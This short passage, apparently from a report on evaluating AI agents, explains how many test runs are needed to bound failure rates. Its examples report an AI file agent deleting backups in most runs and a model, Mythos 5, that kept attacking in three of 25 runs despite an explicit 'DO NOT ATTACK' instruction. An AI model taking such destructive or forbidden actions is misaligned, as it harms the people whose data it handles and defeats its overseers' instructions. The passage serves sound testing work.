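Each of these tests needs enough runs. If the file agent deleted the backups in 60 per cent of runs before the repair and in none of 20 runs after it, the repair clearly had an effect, but the true failure probability could still be as high as 14 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a failure.

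A direct instruction does not always prevent a failure. Besides their 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary that Mythos 5 was working from. The model had previously attacked in every sample, and it still attacked in three of 25. The true rate after this change could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. With only five runs, they would have had about an even chance of seeing no attacks and concluding that the problem was solved.
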